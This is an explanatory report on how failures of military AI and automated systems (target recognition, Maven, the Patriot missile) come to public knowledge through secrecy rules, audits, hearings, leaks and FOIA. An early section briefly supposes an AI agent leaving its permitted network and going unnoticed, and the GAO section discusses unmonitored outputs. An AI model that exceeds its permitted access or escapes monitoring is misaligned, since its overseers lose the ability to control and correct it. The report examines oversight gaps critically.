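# How information about failed AI-enabled military systems reaches the public

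## The channels between a military failure and the public

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, steer drones and boats, and sort intelligence. Sometimes these systems fail, in a test or in combat, meaning that they don't do what their users were told they would do. Soldiers, testers and engineers learn of a failure first, and most of them are not allowed to talk about it. The public learns of it, if at all, through a handful of channels, such as audits, hearings and leaks. These channels differ from country to country. Those around the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) are based largely on published law, so an outsider can at least trace how they are supposed to work.

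In December 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a failed test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well with data from one sensor, which viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile from a slant. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* brought Simpson's remarks to the public, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also reported them that month. If he had not mentioned the test, it would probably have remained unknown outside the Air Force. The program's name, its maker and the date of the test are still not public.

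### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a breakdown, such as an engine stopping, a radio link dropping or a drone flying into a hillside. Breakdowns leave wreckage, repair bills and often witnesses, and a crash in a public place is hard to deny.

Simpson's program was accurate on paper but wrong in use because conditions had changed from those its builders had prepared it for. Engineers call such software brittle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that brittleness comes from training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Armies are prone to it because they have a great deal of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles. Such a failure produces a wrong entry on a list, and victims if someone acts on that entry, but no wreckage of the system itself.

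Much of the software at risk is decision support, which proposes targets or actions to people who formally decide. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, an Army corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That leaves far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake or talk about one. Air Force Times puts Maven's overall accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, but that figure does not show whether Maven made a mistake in any particular strike.

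The remaining kind of failure is misbehaviour, in which an AI system acts against its instructions or its operators' intentions even though nothing has broken and nobody has fed it bad data. For example, an agent told to stay inside one network might enter another and still finish its task. The evidence is then a log of commands, perhaps with the model's written reasoning. If nobody keeps or reads the log, the misbehaviour may go unnoticed.

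These kinds of failure can look identical from outside, and only the internal records can distinguish them. A crater in the wrong place could result from a faulty fuse, a misread image, a program that acted against its instructions, or a tired officer.

### What the law lets officials withhold

Those records belong to the government or to a contractor, and either can withhold them on three main legal grounds. Classification is the strongest. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) still sets the rules. An authorised official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe, and if it belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for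 serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Classification normally lasts ten years and can last 25.

The order also forbids officials to classify anything to conceal error or lawbreaking, or to prevent embarrassment. This ban does little to expose failed weapons, because a flaw in a targeting system is both an embarrassment and a vulnerability, and the official need only cite the vulnerability. The order encourages "authorized holders" to challenge improper classification, but they can already read the document.

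Controlled unclassified information is material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. ISOO (2026), the office that supervises the system, restated agencies' duties in September 2026. The federal rules, as printed in the eCFR, lean towards openness. Agencies may not use these controls to restrict access improperly, and they may share the material with Congress without a formal agreement. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) covers 40 types of documents from earlier work on aid to Ukraine. Evaluators found that 28 lacked the required label or carried an outdated one. Eight of the other 12 were restricted to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors, which by official definition excludes Congress. The evaluators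 attributed this practice partly to confusing guidance, which the Pentagon agreed to correct. The sample is small and unrelated to AI.

The Pentagon can withhold unclassified information that would reveal a failure. In December 2018, *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) exempted information about Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven system, from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, classed it as "critical infrastructure security information", a legal category for sensitive but unclassified material. The exempted information includes the testing of algorithms, "relative weaknesses" and "performance metrics". She acknowledged that release would have some public value but judged the risk greater. Nine months before her decision, a reporter had requested records on Google's role in Maven.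 Two months after the decision, the Pentagon replied that it had found 5,000 pages and would release none (The Intercept, 2019).

The Pentagon also cited trade secrets when it refused the Maven request. The Act exempts them, and a supplier of AI can argue that its training data or model design is worth money to a rival. The Maven case did not settle how widely that argument applies. When the reporter sued, the Pentagon defended its refusal on the critical-infrastructure ground alone and reserved the others, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Six and a half years after the request, the court could not rule even on that ground because the department's affidavit was too brief and general. Blutstein (2024) adds in *Court opinion issued Sept. 13, 2024* that the court warned the government to raise every exemption next time.

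### Channels inside government

The Pentagon's inspector general, who cannot be a member of the armed forces, opens audits on his or her own judgement and also receives complaints. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* allow the inspector general to subpoena witnesses outside the federal workforce, including contractors. They also allow the Secretary of Defense to forbid an audit, even one already under way, if it needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other national-security matters. The inspector general must then notify committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30, but neither has to tell the public. An AI that proposes targets uses plans and intelligence, so the secretary could easily have grounds to forbid an audit of one. Published notices can also contain almost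 no information. In June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" and stated only that its objective was classified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, usually because a committee asks or a statute requires it. GAO has broad legal access to records. Under *31 USC 716*, its head, the Comptroller General, may inspect agency records and, if an agency stalls, send a formal request that the agency's head must answer within 20 days. After that, the Comptroller General can sue. The Comptroller General can also subpoena records from people outside government, according to the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. GAO may be unable to compel access to intelligence, though a Pentagon directive instructs staff not to deny such requests categorically, according to FAS's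 *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) found that GAO had carried out 741 engagements at the Pentagon in just under three years and had reported significant delays in only five. The audit examined three of the five, all involving highly sensitive records, which the Pentagon had taken 10 to 23 months to hand over. GAO never sent the formal request that would have started the 20-day deadline. Access is therefore good for ordinary records but slow for the highly sensitive kind that a military AI generates.

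The Pentagon cannot veto GAO's findings, but it reviews drafts that may contain protected information, and GAO has no authority to decide what is classified. In February 2025 GAO reported that, over the previous review period, reviews for controlled unclassified information had averaged 54 days and reviews for classified information 74 days, against a deadline of 30 days. One review took 182 days. Some reports are never made public. GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists only their titles, including that of a 2021 report on integrating sensor data from the newest fighter aircraft.

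Test reports come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons trials. Congress created the office in 1983 and receives an annual report from it, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*, which covers the cuts of May 2025. Its staff follow individual programmes and see their test data, including classified data, but only for programmes on the office's oversight list, which had 173 entries in 2025 according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A laboratory experiment such as the one Simpson described would not ordinarily be on the list. Because the office is part of the Pentagon, the same secrecy rules apply to what it publishes.

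Congress can also ask for information directly. A committee can call a hearing, or use a bill or its accompanying report to require someone to investigate and report back. GAO's review of the test office began with a provision in a Senate report. GAO briefed the defence committees in May 2026 and published at the end of June, so lawmakers had the preliminary findings a month or more before the public. Members can demand more than a journalist can, but they have to know what to ask, and they often rely on witnesses the Pentagon selects. A committee can also hold a hearing in private, and a department can put the awkward part of its answer in a classified annex.

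### Channels outside it

Trade reporters cover the arms industry for people who work in it, and they get much of their material from officers speaking at conferences. At a 2025 conference, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude described an experiment near Las Vegas in which six industry teams and one military team used AI to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* carried his account, in which he called the work "eye-opening" and said it also exposed the software's limits. ("Hallucinations" are plausible but false outputs.) Simpson, too, had told his story as a reason to continue with better data, and this channel favours failures that come with such reassuring lessons.

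Reporters also learn things by being around officials. *NYT v. Pentagon Opinion* (2026) describes a New York Times reporter who had held a Pentagon pass almost continuously since 2004, attended hundreds of briefings and could question officials at short notice. Officials have little power to stop an American newspaper from printing what it knows, but they can stop talking to it or take away its reporters' passes. The lawsuit was about the loss of passes.

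A leak occurs when an insider passes internal material to an outsider without permission. It is limited to what the insider can access, so it can be very detailed about one project and reveal nothing about a neighboring one. Once a journalist has the document, the government's main remedy is to punish the source. Under Obama's executive order on classified information, a leaked secret does not automatically cease to be classified, which gives officials a reason to refuse even to confirm it. Whistleblower law protects complaints to certain recipients, such as an inspector general, but generally not to newspapers.

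Anyone may file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency searches its own files and makes the first decision on what to release, and the requester can then sue. The Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 77,423 new requests and shows that the department released some information in 91% of cases where it located documents. Most of those releases were partial, which can mean that the department withheld one name or nearly everything. For 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*, a reporter requested information about generative-AI work at an Air Force laboratory and received whole pages of redactions.

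Even a released document may leave the facts unclear. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on contract papers released through a lawsuit, including a clause asking for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then wrote that it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the clause. In the later contract for classified networks, the section on testing and refining the models is entirely blacked out.

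Outside investigators can begin without permission. Journalists, human-rights groups and United Nations experts compare satellite images, videos, weapon fragments and witness accounts, and they can often establish what a weapon hit and when. Satellite companies can withhold images, and governments can keep investigators away from the site. The bigger limit is that a photograph does not show what was on the screen of the officer who approved the strike. After the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, former military officials were the ones who blamed stale data that people had put into Maven, according to Air Force Times.

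Companies have the logs that those investigators lack, at least where a model runs on their own machines. Disclosure usually starts when a company decides to investigate, and its lawyers and executives, and possibly a military customer, have a say in what it publishes. According to ISOO, contracts that involve controlled unclassified information must specify how to identify controlled material that the contractor develops, and the penalties for misuse. A company's finding about a flaw in its own product could therefore be marked as controlled.

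### Four questions for every case

For any failure, useful questions are who first knew, who first told the public, how long that took and what information is still missing. Some people who tell the public have a duty to report, while others choose to. The lag is the time from the failure to the first public report. A separate lag runs to the first official public document, which may come years later or not at all.

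The public has learned little about the failure of the Air Force's missile-recognition program. The testers knew about it first, and a general chose to disclose it. Outsiders can't calculate how long that took, because the published account describes the test only as "recent". The account also omits the test report, the names of the program and its maker, and whether anyone corrected the software before another unit used it.

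## The Patriot missile, 1991 and 2003

The public knows much more about the failures of the Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. It failed in two wars, in 1991 and 2003, and over the following years auditors, a committee of Congress, a university professor and a British inquiry each published part of the explanation. The Patriot did not use machine learning in those years; engineers wrote its rules by hand. It is still a fair guide to how the public learns of bad automated judgements, because its computer sorted objects in the sky into threats and harmless traffic within seconds, and its crews came to rely on the result.

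A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a computer and a crew, and usually eight launchers. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft over Europe. In the late 1980s the Army began adapting it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. In the Gulf War of 1991 it faced an Iraqi version of the Scud that flew further and faster than the original. Iraq fired 81 of them, nearly all at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

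### The shrinking success rate

On 30 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, told reporters that Patriots had been fired at 33 Scuds and had destroyed all of them. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, compiled this and many similar statements for the Congressional Research Service.

Within days of the first launches, reporters had reason to doubt claims of the Patriot's success. On 20 January, journalists in Riyadh told a military briefer that they had just visited a crater about ten feet deep, with pieces of missile lying around. He said he had no report of it and that, according to his information, Patriots had destroyed all four Scuds aimed at the city. The next day, a Pentagon briefer explained that officials had decided to "fuzz it up a little bit" when reporters asked how many Patriots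 the Army was firing. Saudi officials said they would limit video coverage of the damage. Journalists could not match the craters they saw to particular launches.

The official figure then fell for 20 months. Hildreth's compilation, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) together give the sequence:

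| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | Schwarzkopf | All 33 Scuds engaged were destroyed |
| 15 February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 intercepted |
| March 1991 | Army | 45 of 47 intercepted |
| December 1991 | Army | Success against over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, with high confidence of a destroyed warhead in only 25% of cases |
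| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of cases |

GAO counted evidence as strong when, for example, someone recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showed a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. For another 16% of engagements it found weaker evidence, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close. The two groups add up to the Army's 25%. GAO's point was that the Army had not collected the data needed to determine whether the other Patriots had hit, not that all of them had missed.

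These figures do not all measure the same thing. Schwarzkopf spoke of destroyed missiles, and Bush spoke of intercepted ones. The Army officer who managed the Patriot project counted an engagement as a success even if the warhead survived, as long as it fell outside the protected area. The figures fell partly because the definition of success became stricter and partly because evidence of success proved unreliable.

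The weakest evidence came from the Patriot itself. A Patriot of that period was designed to explode near its target and spray it with fragments. If it exploded close to where the computer had predicted the Scud would be, the crew's screen showed a "probable kill", though the computer could not tell whether any fragment had hit. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse fired at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Many Scuds also broke up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets. From the ground, every explosion looked like a success. As with the Air Force's missile-recognition program, the measure of success came from the system's own calculations.

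Recordings could have corrected the error, but the Patriot had no built-in recorder. Israeli commanders connected portable recorders, but American commanders decided not to connect theirs because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

The Army then relied on two documents, which GAO's director for Army issues criticized in testimony to Congress. One was a spreadsheet that an Army training command had filled in from telephone calls. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, reported that it credited some crews with destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. This did not surprise the spreadsheet's owner, who had meant it as a way to keep up with events and had never checked it. The other document was one engineer's draft study of ground damage, which covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. He spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached a crater after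 someone had filled it in. If nobody had found damage from a warhead, he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed it, although some units had not looked for damage. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" showed a fuel tank.

### Theodore Postol's television tapes

Most of this material was secret, so outsiders needed another source. Theodore Postol, a professor of science and national security policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used publicly available television news footage of Patriots trying to intercept Scuds at night.

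In the footage, an exploding Patriot appears as a bright cloud that stays almost still while the Scud flies on. Postol estimated the distance between the two frame by frame, using the likely speed of the Scud and size of the burst as his scale. The distance matters because the density of the fragments falls with the square of the distance. A Patriot that explodes 30 metres away is one-ninth as likely to do damage as one at 10 metres, and one at 100 metres is one-hundredth as likely. In one engagement that Postol (1992) described to Congress, the warhead came out of the cloud and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. He thought the Patriot had homed in on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank.

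Postol's tapes covered roughly 30% of all engagements. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists 31 intercept attempts that he could judge. He called 24 of them clear misses, some by more than 1,800 metres. In the other seven the fireball hid the Scud, and he accepted two of these, possibly three, as hits. He saw no sign that any Patriot had destroyed a warhead.

The Army and Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, disputed Postol's method. A Raytheon manager, Robert Stein, published a rebuttal in the journal that had carried Postol's article. At the House hearing, two outside experts, Peter Zimmerman and Charles Zraket, took the same side, using charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. Zimmerman pointed out that a television camera takes a picture every thirtieth of a second, in which time a Scud travels about 35 metres, so the Patriot will always seem to explode late and behind its target.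 Zraket argued that something must have stopped the Scuds, because each carries 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to flatten most houses, and dozens had fallen near cities without doing so.

Zraket's argument is somewhat persuasive for cities, but many of the supposedly destroyed warheads fell in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. The House committee also found that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds although no Patriot had fired at them.

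The committee's senior minority member, Frank Horton, asked GAO to examine Postol's evidence. On 1 October 1992 GAO reported that television footage could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. The experts it consulted, some from the Army and industry, objected that the pictures were two-dimensional, that a single camera cannot measure how far a Patriot missed its target, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO itself did no technical analysis of the tapes.

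The slow frame rate is a weak objection to Postol's larger miss distances. GAO's experts put the resulting error at up to 70 metres, which cannot by itself make a hit look like a miss of several hundred metres. The doubts about scale and splicing are harder to answer. The tapes do not give a reliable success rate, but Postol didn't need one to show that the Army's rate was unproven.

### The hearing of April 1992

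A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations took up the dispute and held its hearing on 7 April 1992. Its investigators read the Army's secret assessments, interviewed officials in the Pentagon and the Patriot office, and brought in analysts from GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Hildreth, one of those analysts, could not publish the classified data, so he described the Army's method and how often the data supported it. The Army had set out six steps for judging an engagement, from the Scud's launch to the damage on the ground. Hildreth found credible evidence at every step for only one claimed kill.

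The subcommittee also heard from Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, who testified that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more. During the war, Israeli experts had studied the intercepts together with people from Raytheon and the US Army, so some Americans had reason to doubt the public figures while their superiors were still announcing them.

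The Army redid its assessment under pressure, after the subcommittee's staff had begun to investigate but before anyone testified, and dropped the telephone spreadsheet. Major General Jay Garner presented the lower figures at the hearing. He still called the Patriot's record "a miracle performance", while conceding that the Army had no scientific proof of it. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* credited Postol with the change, but project officials told GAO that they had noticed the assessment's weaknesses themselves and had held it back from Army headquarters.

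The public also learned that nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices had worked on the analysis with Raytheon staff, and that by April the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its help. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that officials and Raytheon had misled Congress and the public, though it thought many of the speakers, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, had probably not known the claims were false.

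By then, Congress had been making decisions based on the old numbers for over a year. According to Hildreth, the Patriot's reputation had helped justify budget requests for the system and for the much larger plan to defend the United States against missiles.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. No Patriot fired at it. The battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours, and a computer error made its radar search for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) traced the error to the way the computer handled time.

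When the Patriot's radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and examines only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To convert this count to seconds, the computer in effect multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, the number system computers use, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimals. The Patriot did its arithmetic with 24 bits (binary digits), so it had to cut the fraction short.

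The cut lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travels 687 metres in that time at about 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures.

The range gate had shifted by 55 metres after eight hours and by 137 metres after 20. GAO calculated that after about 20 hours the shift would be large enough for the system to lose the Scud. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The computer ran its program exactly as written.

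The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The office released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift. It did not specify how many hours, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

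The explanation reached the public over several months. On 26 February a Pentagon general, Thomas Kelly, said that he did not yet know the facts. In June the Army announced the results of its investigation but left out that a simple restart might have prevented the failure. The Associated Press found this in internal papers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and The Seattle Times ran the AP story in August as *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). According to the papers, the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it was already in the country when the soldiers died the next day. This is consistent with GAO's date for its arrival at Dhahran.

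GAO released its own report on 27 February 1992, a year and two days after the attack. The chairman of a House science subcommittee had asked for it. GAO staff checked the Army's account against the program code and took part in a simulation at the Army's test facility. At the subcommittee's request, they did not send the Pentagon a draft for comment, but they did discuss the facts with officials.

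### Two aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent out an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

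On 2 April 2003 a battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Both batteries and the command centre belonged to the same air-defence system. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the others seem more certain, and the centre ordered two launches. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

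News of the deaths came quickly. Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* shows the general in charge of the air campaign answering questions about friendly fire by 5 April. Later that month US Central Command, which ran the war, said that a Patriot had probably hit the F/A-18, as Fox News reported in *Centcom Patriot May Have Been Responsible for Downed U.S. Fighter Jet*. The reasons took much longer to emerge, and journalists reported some of them first. In July 2003 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) described an internal Army briefing on the incidents. In February 2004 a Texas television reporter who had spent the war with a Patriot battery revealed that friendly aircraft had shown up on its radars as incoming missiles. The Army had kept the circumstances secret until then, according to CBS-11 News (2004).

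On 14 May 2004, nearly 14 months after the Tornado's loss, Britain and the United States each published findings on it. The British were far more open. A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains each one. Five concerned the Patriot and how the US Army used it. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, when it should have covered only those Iraq had. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early "and to trust the Patriot system", but not to spot false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. The Board also found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

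The Board named "autonomous" operation as another factor, meaning that the crew was working with limited communications, not that a machine was acting alone. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, and they lacked one set of IFF codes.

Central Command gave a much narrower explanation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. The article does not mention the computer's broad criteria or what the Army had taught crews about trusting the computer.

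Its summary on the F/A-18 came out on a Friday evening in December 2004, 20 months after White's death. A spokeswoman said it was delayed because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know the review's outcome. The summary covers the sequence of reports and orders but, as The Washington Post pointed out, does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

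The Defense Science Board gave the fullest American answer in January 2005, when it published a short summary of a classified report. The Board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and confirmed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 war, in which allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles. Even if the software had misclassified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the number of missiles engaged.

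The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It also wrote that the IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and that the Board was puzzled why nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Crew training was also slow to improve, and about a decade later DOT&E still rated it inadequate for complex engagements.

### Why so much came out

Wreckage and bodies helped make the failures public because officials had to explain them, however slowly. Officials did not have to account for similar evidence when they reported the interception rate. A Scud that lands in the desert leaves a crater that perhaps nobody visits, and the false figure stood for over a year.

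The Tornado's crew were British, so the British government had a reason to investigate and its own evidence. The Board of Inquiry had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and the minister responsible, Caplin (2004), placed its summary in the library of the House of Commons. But allied deaths do not guarantee an explanation. Six days after the Tornado's loss, an American attack aircraft fired on a British armoured vehicle and killed a soldier. The report on that attack took almost three years to reach Parliament, largely because Britain was trying to persuade the United States to declassify its own findings, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. In the Tornado case, the US Army had shared information openly, although the British had trouble getting technical data in a usable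 format.

Postol could question the Patriot's record because its 1991 engagements happened to take place above cities full of television crews. Their footage gave him evidence that, unusually for a critic, neither the Army nor Raytheon controlled. The 2003 errors happened on radar screens, which left outsiders no equivalent evidence to study. Even for 1991, the tapes could only raise doubts about the Army's claims. Establishing that the Army's own records did not support those claims required a committee that had access to secret files and was willing to use it against a popular weapon.

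In a more recent case, the military again admitted the error quickly and explained it slowly. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet over the Red Sea, and both aviators survived. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that Central Command acknowledged the incident the same day. The findings of the Navy's investigation appeared about a year later in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). By then the Navy had removed the ship's captain, but it declined to say what other action it had taken.

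## Audits and test reports on Pentagon AI, 2022 to 2026

Officials eventually have to explain why a missile battery shot down an aircraft, but they face no such pressure when a program mislabels a truck in a satellite image. The public therefore depends on examiners to look for such errors. Since 2022, GAO and the inspector general have examined the Pentagon's AI, and GAO has also examined DOT&E, the office that oversees weapons tests. They have published a good deal about staffing, paperwork and policy but very little about whether any particular AI system works, and the best-known accuracy figures for a Pentagon AI came from Bloomberg.

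### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its ethical principles for AI and the work of putting them into practice. The official aims of Responsible AI include faster adoption, on the theory that troops will use software sooner if they trust it. A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025 had asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out and overseeing its own guidance. The audit took just over two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

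GAO surveyed ten components of the department and asked each about one use of AI. The ten were the five armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own.

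EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results of GAO's survey. Seven components expected someone to monitor their system's outputs continuously once it was in use, and the other three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. The answers on formal structure were better. Nine components had set up or begun to set up an oversight body in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and the public saw the answers 14 months after it closed, although GAO updated its summaries of the ten cases to March 2026.

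The most worrying answers came from the three components that did not know about monitoring. A system whose outputs nobody watches could act against its instructions for a long time before anyone noticed. But "don't know" could mean that nobody had decided, or only that the official who filled in the survey worked in a different office from the people who had.

EconoTimes also reports GAO's warning that the ten cases cannot show how widely the findings apply. Officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three in ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If one AI use in 20 had suffered a serious failure, a random sample of ten would include none of those failures about 60% of the time. A component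 may also run one project carefully and neglect another, which would not show in its answer about a single project.

A larger sample would not have revealed much about failures, because GAO was answering the Senate's question, which was about guidance. The question about operational risks comes closest to covering failures, but it concerns only what might go wrong. Neither GAO's key takeaways nor the accounts by Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes mention an error rate, failed test or incident at any of the ten components. A committee that wanted to know how often target-recognition software picks the wrong object would have to ask for that specifically.

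Two of the survey responses reported in Bot Mutiny help explain why such a question would be hard to answer. The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for Responsible AI were not available in its classified environment. The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If the Air Force cannot see how a supplier's model works, an auditor who relies on the Air Force's answers cannot either. GAO could subpoena the supplier's records, but only where a law or an agreement gives it access to them.

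### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets policy on AI, and the Pentagon's components, such as the military services, carry it out. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, and its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganising. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, so its head now reports to an under secretary in charge of research instead of the deputy secretary of defence.

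In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for Responsible AI with 64 lines of effort. According to the CDAO's own records, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. That is slow progress, but the number is a poor measure of safety. For example, one of the first efforts the department completed was to appoint a Responsible AI lead in each component, which does not by itself show whether the component's software is reliable.

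The department's Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent forum for officials from its different parts, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that problems they ran into during the gap "would have benefited from collaboration". For example, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had trouble finding out how other components worked. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so GAO recommended that the CDAO define members' roles and how often they should meet. Such a forum also matters for disclosure because one unit could use it to warn another about a fault, and an auditor could later look there for the warning.

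GAO also recommended that the CDAO address its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. Its record on earlier GAO recommendations is mixed. GAO had told it to define which employees count as its AI workforce, and was still waiting for an update in September 2025. After a 2022 audit of the department's AI strategy, GAO was satisfied when the Pentagon included the principles of GAO's accountability framework in a new strategy and told components to follow them.

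GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* makes a more useful recommendation, that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies change their policies to require officials to systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases and share them. All four agreed. If the Pentagon does this properly, it will create some of the records that auditors now lack. But the recommendation concerns purchasing, so an official could satisfy it by recording lessons about contracts and prices without mentioning a failed test.

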